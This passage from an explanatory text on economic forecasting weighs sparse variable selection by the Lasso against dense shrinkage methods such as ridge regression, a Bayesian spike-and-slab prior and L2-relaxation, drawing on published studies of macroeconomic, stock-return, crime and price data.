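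De Mol and colleagues suspected that the panel contained clusters of correlated series, from which the Lasso picked one that was not necessarily the most meaningful. Similarly, the ten Lassos fitted to the housing survey selected different lists of predictors but predicted about equally well.

Completely different lists of predictors can give similar forecasts when the series share a common factor. Suppose every series is the sum of the same factor and its own independent noise, every pair of series has a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome depends only on the factor. The average of k series then captures a share k/(k + 1) of the factor's variance. One series captures half, ten capture 91% and all 131 capture 99%. The averages of two sets of ten with no series in common have a correlation of 0.91.

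In this example, the best linear forecast from all 131 series gives each of them the same small weight. Although the relation is dense, a forecast from almost any ten of the series is nearly as good. De Mol and colleagues similarly concluded that the series in their data were collinear rather than sparse, and that a few of them could represent the common factors.

They also proved that, when the series share a few strong common factors, the best linear forecast from all the series approaches the forecast from the unobserved factors as the number of series grows. Ridge regression can reach the same forecast if its penalty rises with the number of series at a suitable rate, but they proved no such result for the Lasso.

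### A prior that separates selection from shrinkage

The Lasso is a poor tool for deciding whether a relation is sparse, because the same λ that shrinks the coefficients also sets some of them to zero. Giannone and colleagues used a Bayesian model that treats selection and shrinkage separately. A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution for the unknown quantities and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. Their prior for each coefficient is

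$$\beta_j\sim\begin{cases}N(0,\sigma^2\gamma^2)&\text{with probability }q\\[2pt]0&\text{with probability }1-q\end{cases}$$

where σ² is the noise variance. The inclusion probability q determines how many predictors matter, and γ² determines how large their coefficients tend to be. A low q means a sparse relation. With q = 1 the model keeps every predictor and becomes ridge regression.

Giannone and colleagues argue that a fair test of sparsity must allow the model to shrink coefficients. A model that could not shrink them would have to drop predictors to avoid overfitting, so it would come out sparse almost regardless of the data.

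They considered every value of q between zero and one equally likely in advance. They did the same for the share of the outcome's variance that the p predictors explain, which for standardised predictors is roughly

$$R^2=\frac{q\,p\,\gamma^2}{q\,p\,\gamma^2+1}$$

Suppose 130 predictors explain 20% of the variance, so that qpγ² is 0.25. If only five of them matter, their coefficients are typically about 0.22σ in size, compared with about 0.04σ if all 130 matter. The prior therefore allows the same predictive power to come from a few large effects or many small ones.

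Giannone and colleagues checked whether the model could tell these cases apart by simulating 200 observations on 100 correlated predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 affected the outcome. When the predictors explained 25% or 50% of the variance, the estimates of q were mostly close to the truth. When they explained only 5%, the estimates clustered near zero, so a dense relation with little predictive power could look sparse. The model also recovered the degree of sparsity when the errors had fat tails and unequal variances.

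The Lasso with a theory-based penalty did well only when few predictors mattered and together they predicted the outcome well. When all 100 mattered, it selected far too few. In a simplified calculation with uncorrelated predictors, the entry threshold for this sample size is about 0.27σ. If five equally important predictors explain half of the variance, each has a coefficient of 0.45σ, and the Lasso selects nearly all of them. If 100 equally important predictors explain the same share, each has a coefficient of 0.1σ, and the Lasso selects fewer than one of them on average.

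The Bayesian model can also get the selection wrong, and may report a dense relation when the true one is sparse. This can happen when a few real predictors are highly correlated with a large number of useless ones, which are not very correlated with one another. A combination of the useless predictors can then reproduce the real ones. Giannone and colleagues doubt that this counts as a failure, since the dense and sparse models make nearly the same forecasts. But the difference is important to a forecaster who wants to know which predictors matter.

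### Six economic data sets

Giannone and colleagues then applied the model to six well-known data sets. The last column of the table describes the values of q that the data best supported.

| Outcome | Candidate predictors | Observations | Favoured share of predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 23% |
| Economic growth across countries, 1960–85 | 60 | 90 countries | All |
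| US stock returns above the Treasury bill rate | 16 | 68 years | All, but with very little evidence |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | An intermediate share |
| Change in murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
| Court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | All |

Only the crime data showed a clear sparse pattern. Income squared had a posterior inclusion probability of 65%, and the next most likely predictor had about 10%. Even here the choice was uncertain, because models without income squared held about a third of the posterior probability. The candidate predictors also included many transformations and products of the same few controls, so another version of income could perhaps have predicted about as well.

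For industrial production, the favoured share corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors. The data were fairly informative about how many predictors to use, but much less so about which ones. Giannone and colleagues found none that the model systematically excluded. If the data had identified which 30 to use, those predictors would have had inclusion probabilities near one and the other 100 near zero. Collinearity probably accounts for part of the uncertainty about which predictors to use.

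The six results support dense models, which use every predictor, to different degrees. The evidence was fairly strong for economic growth and the court rulings. For the aggregate stock market, the 68 annual observations barely changed the prior, so that result provides little evidence for or against a dense model.

Giannone and colleagues also held q at a low value, which assumes from the start that only a few predictors matter. Some predictors then stood out more clearly, and the model excluded others more often. A researcher who makes this assumption will therefore see a clearer pattern than the data support.

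### What short lists cost in accuracy

The inclusion probabilities describe the estimation sample, so Giannone and colleagues also compared forecasts on data they had not used for estimation. Their main forecast averaged over all the models, weighted by posterior probability. They compared it with averages restricted to models of at most five or ten predictors, single models with the same limits, ridge regression, and many versions of the Lasso and post-Lasso whose λ was set by cross-validation, by theory, or to give five or ten predictors.

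Restricting the size of the models generally made forecasts worse, except in the crime data. Averaging several small models usually worked better than relying on one. The Lasso and the other selection methods beat the full average in only a few cases, and by small margins. For industrial production, the full-sample estimates indicated that models with around 30 predictors were more accurate than very small models or the model with all 130.

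This comparison combines two possible disadvantages of a short list of predictors. The list omits predictors that might help a little, and it commits the forecaster to one choice when several are almost equally plausible. Averaging small models removes much of the second disadvantage without making any model larger, so it can help even when the true relation is sparse.

Giannone and colleagues judged forecasts by squared errors and by log predictive scores, which measure how much probability a forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The squared errors are the fairer test of the Lasso, because to compute the Lasso's log scores they had to ignore the uncertainty about which predictors belonged in the model. There is no agreed way to include that uncertainty.

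Giannone and colleagues also searched the models that had appeared in their estimation for the one that forecast best in hindsight. The full average had a squared error 25% higher than this model's for industrial production, 29% higher for economic growth, 45% higher for the court rulings and 5% higher for the crime data. Some fixed lists of predictors would thus have forecast very well, but nobody could have identified them at the time. Part of the gap is luck, because they picked the best model using the same outcomes on which they measured its error.

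### How much depends on the prior

Fava and Lopes (2020) re-examined the model of Giannone and colleagues in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity* and found that the pattern of sparsity was sensitive to the prior distribution of the coefficients. In their view, the apparent absence of sparsity could itself be an illusion.

A single uncorrelated predictor is enough to show why the prior matters. Let z be its least-squares coefficient divided by the standard error, and let r be the typical size of a non-zero coefficient under the prior, also in standard errors. The posterior odds that the predictor belongs in the model are

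$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}\right)$$

The next table uses q = 0.25 and compares a prior that expects small effects with one that expects large ones.

| Estimate, in standard errors (z) | Inclusion probability, small effects expected (r = 2) | Inclusion probability, large effects expected (r = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 3% |
| 1 | 18% | 5% |
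| 2 | 42% | 19% |
| 3 | 85% | 74% |

Both columns use the same data. For a forecaster who expects large effects, an estimate near zero is strong evidence that the predictor has no effect, so most weak candidates drop out. If the forecaster expects small effects instead, the same estimate is quite compatible with a real but tiny coefficient, and even a predictor whose estimate is exactly zero has a 13% chance of inclusion.

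No predictor is clearly excluded in the industrial production data. This may only mean that the data cannot rule out small effects, so it does not prove that all the predictors help. Similarly, when a model that expects large effects selects only a few predictors, that does not show that the others are useless.

Giannone and colleagues estimated γ along with q instead of simply choosing a value of r, so the data helped determine how large the effects were. They also reported similar results when the non-zero coefficients could come from two normal distributions, one wide and one narrow. In their simulations the method still worked when the true coefficients followed other distributions, but they acknowledged that it might perform poorly if their assumption about the coefficients was far from the truth. Their more cautious claim is that these data do not look sparse under some reasonable priors.

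This criticism applies less to the forecast comparison than to the inclusion probabilities. A different prior could change which predictors look relevant, but not how well the existing forecasts performed. Because that performance depends on the prior used to make the forecasts, it supports this combination of shrinkage and averaging but does not prove that the underlying relations are dense.

### Stock characteristics

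Stock returns are harder to forecast accurately because so little of their variation is predictable, but some data sets are large enough to detect very weak effects. In *Dissecting Characteristics Nonparametrically*, Freyberger, Neuhierl and Weber (2020) used the adaptive group Lasso to study which firm characteristics help predict stock returns. They modelled each characteristic's effect on returns as a flexible curve and treated the curve's coefficients as one group. Many previously proposed predictors added no information once the others were in the model, and non-linear effects were important.

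Giannone and colleagues analysed stock data from an earlier version of this study, with 36 characteristics. They replaced each characteristic with four indicators of where a firm ranked among all firms that month, which gave 144 candidate predictors. Their results favoured including an intermediate share of the indicators, and none of the models sampled had fewer than ten. As with industrial production, it was unclear which indicators belonged in the model.

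The two analyses count different things, so this result need not conflict with selecting a short list. Suppose nine of the 36 characteristics matter and each needs all four of its indicators. The list of characteristics is then short, but 36 of the 144 coefficients are non-zero, an intermediate share of 25%. The group penalty also uses the information that the four indicators belong together, which the model of Giannone and colleagues does not use.

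The large data set makes selection easier. With 1.4 million independent observations, a predictor that explained only 0.01% of the variance would have a coefficient about 12 standard errors from zero. Returns in the same month move together, so the estimates are much less precise than this, but they are still far more precise than those from most macroeconomic data.

Squared forecast error is little help in choosing between rival lists of characteristics here, since two quite different lists could have nearly identical errors. In the re-analysis by Giannone and colleagues, even the best single model in hindsight had a squared error only about 0.03% lower than the full average. The forecasts may still matter to an investor, who can spread small gains over thousands of stocks.

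### Predictors that last only minutes

A list of predictors that changes over time can also be useful. Chinco, Clark-Joseph and Ye (2019), in *Sparse Signals in the Cross-Section of Returns*, used the Lasso to forecast individual stock returns one minute ahead, with the recent returns of all the stocks in the market as candidate predictors. They estimated the model repeatedly on rolling windows, and the Lasso improved out-of-sample accuracy. The predictors it selected were few, usually unexpected, and useful only briefly.

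Comparing the lists of selected predictors from different dates, as with the macroeconomic series, would be misleading here. If news about one company briefly helps to forecast another company's shares, a good method should select the first company and drop it soon afterwards, so the lists should overlap little. A method that selected predictors at random would also produce low overlap, so another test is needed to separate real short-lived signals from noise.

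Chinco and colleagues had two pieces of evidence that the Lasso's selections were not random. The selections improved forecasts on new data, and they tended to be stocks with news about their fundamentals, although the Lasso had no information about the news. This link to news supports the choice of predictors in a way that forecast errors alone cannot. But it holds only on average, so it does not show that any particular stock on a given list was a real predictor.

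These results are consistent with the findings for macroeconomic data. Industrial production responds to broad movements that many series share, whereas a return over the next minute may respond to an event at a single firm. Selecting a few predictors can therefore improve forecasts of minute-ahead returns more than forecasts of industrial production.

### Shrinkage without selection in 2025

Chi and colleagues, who include Domenico Giannone, forecast the change in the US unemployment rate with a dense model, which kept all 130 predictors and shrank their coefficients with a quadratic penalty like that of ridge regression. They saw neither strong theory nor empirical evidence in favour of sparse forecasting models, and cited earlier work by Giannone and colleagues. They did not estimate a Lasso, so their results show the value of shrinkage but do not compare it with selection.

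A complexity index was used to compare different amounts of shrinkage. It measures how much each model's fitted forecasts varied in the first estimation sample, relative to those of a model without a penalty. The index is zero for a constant forecast and one when there is no shrinkage. The amount of shrinkage was chosen using data from 1980 to 1999, and the forecasts were tested on later data.

The table gives results for the linear version of their model in the test period. Each entry is the percentage change in quantile loss relative to using the historical quantile as the forecast, so negative numbers are improvements.

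| Complexity | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −7.5 | −4.3 | −26.8 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | −5.6 | −29.5 |
| 0.5 | +17.6 | +2.3 | −24.2 |
| 1.0 | +73.3 | +13.2 | +28.3 |

Without shrinkage, the forecasts were worse than the historical quantile in all three columns. With fairly strong shrinkage, the predictors helped most at the 95th percentile, which describes the risk of a sharp rise in unemployment. The gains were more than two standard errors from zero there but only a little over one at the median, so the evidence that 130 predictors improve an ordinary point forecast is weak.

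The amount of shrinkage that worked best was similar before and after 2000, with a complexity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for most quantiles, so Chi and colleagues could choose it on old data and keep it fixed. The list of predictors the Lasso selects may not be as stable, because close substitutes can replace one another even when the suitable amount of shrinkage stays the same.

Shi and Wang (2025), in *L2-Relaxation for Economic Prediction*, did compare a dense method directly with the Lasso. Their estimator solves

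$$\min_\beta\ \tfrac12\sum_j\beta_j^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad |c_j|\le\tau\ \text{ for every predictor }j$$

where cⱼ is again the covariance between predictor j and the residual, and τ is a tuning parameter. The Lasso solution satisfies the same constraint with τ = λ. Many other sets of coefficients do too, and L2-relaxation takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to spread the weight over many predictors.

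For the earlier pair of close substitutes with a correlation of 0.9, L2-relaxation with τ = 0.30 gives coefficients of about 0.11 and 0.10, while the Lasso gives 0.20 and 0. Swapping the predictors' covariances with the outcome would swap the L2-relaxation coefficients, but they are so similar that the forecast would change very little.

Shi and Wang simulated outcomes and 100 predictors that depended on the same four hidden factors. In one design all the predictors were strongly related to the factors, and in the other only four were. They chose each penalty using the last fifth of the estimation sample. The table shows how much the squared forecast error exceeded the unpredictable part, which was 0.5. The last column uses principal components with the correct number of factors, which a forecaster would not normally know.

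| Factors | Observations | L2-relaxation | Ridge | Lasso | Four principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 0.222 | 0.230 | 0.322 | 0.106 |
| Strong | 100 | 0.108 | 0.117 | 0.184 | 0.055 |
| Strong | 200 | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.103 | 0.037 |
| Weak | 50 | 0.674 | 0.691 | 0.808 | 0.618 |
| Weak | 100 | 0.518 | 0.524 | 0.621 | 0.455 |
| Weak | 200 | 0.378 | 0.398 | 0.447 | 0.338 |

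The Lasso was the least accurate method in every row. Even in the weak-factor design, where four predictors had much larger coefficients than the rest, the small coefficients were worth keeping. But the practical difference is smaller than the excess errors suggest, because they leave out the unpredictable part of the error, 0.5. With that included, the Lasso's total squared error was between 8% and 14% higher than that of L2-relaxation. Both designs are also dense, so these results don't show how the Lasso would perform if most predictors had no effect.

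Shi and Wang then predicted the annual growth of China's producer prices from the same month's growth in 64 other countries. They estimated the models on 90 months and tested them on new data, the 25 months from July 2018 to July 2020. These predictions are not forecasts, because the method needs the other countries' figures for the month it predicts. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

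| Method | All industries | Building materials |
|---|---|---|
| L2-relaxation | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Ridge | 0.92 | 2.02 |
| Lasso | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| Principal components | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| Forward selection | 1.62 | 2.54 |
| Least squares | 1.77 | 2.42 |

For all industries, the Lasso's predictions were too low by an average of 0.94 percentage points. This persistent error accounts for nearly half of its mean squared error. L2-relaxation's average error was close to zero.

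The test covers only 25 months and the annual growth rates overlap, so it contains only a few independent observations. The ranking of the methods also depended on which price series was being forecast. For building materials, the Lasso was more accurate than ridge, even though Shi and Wang's factor model implies a dense relation for both series.
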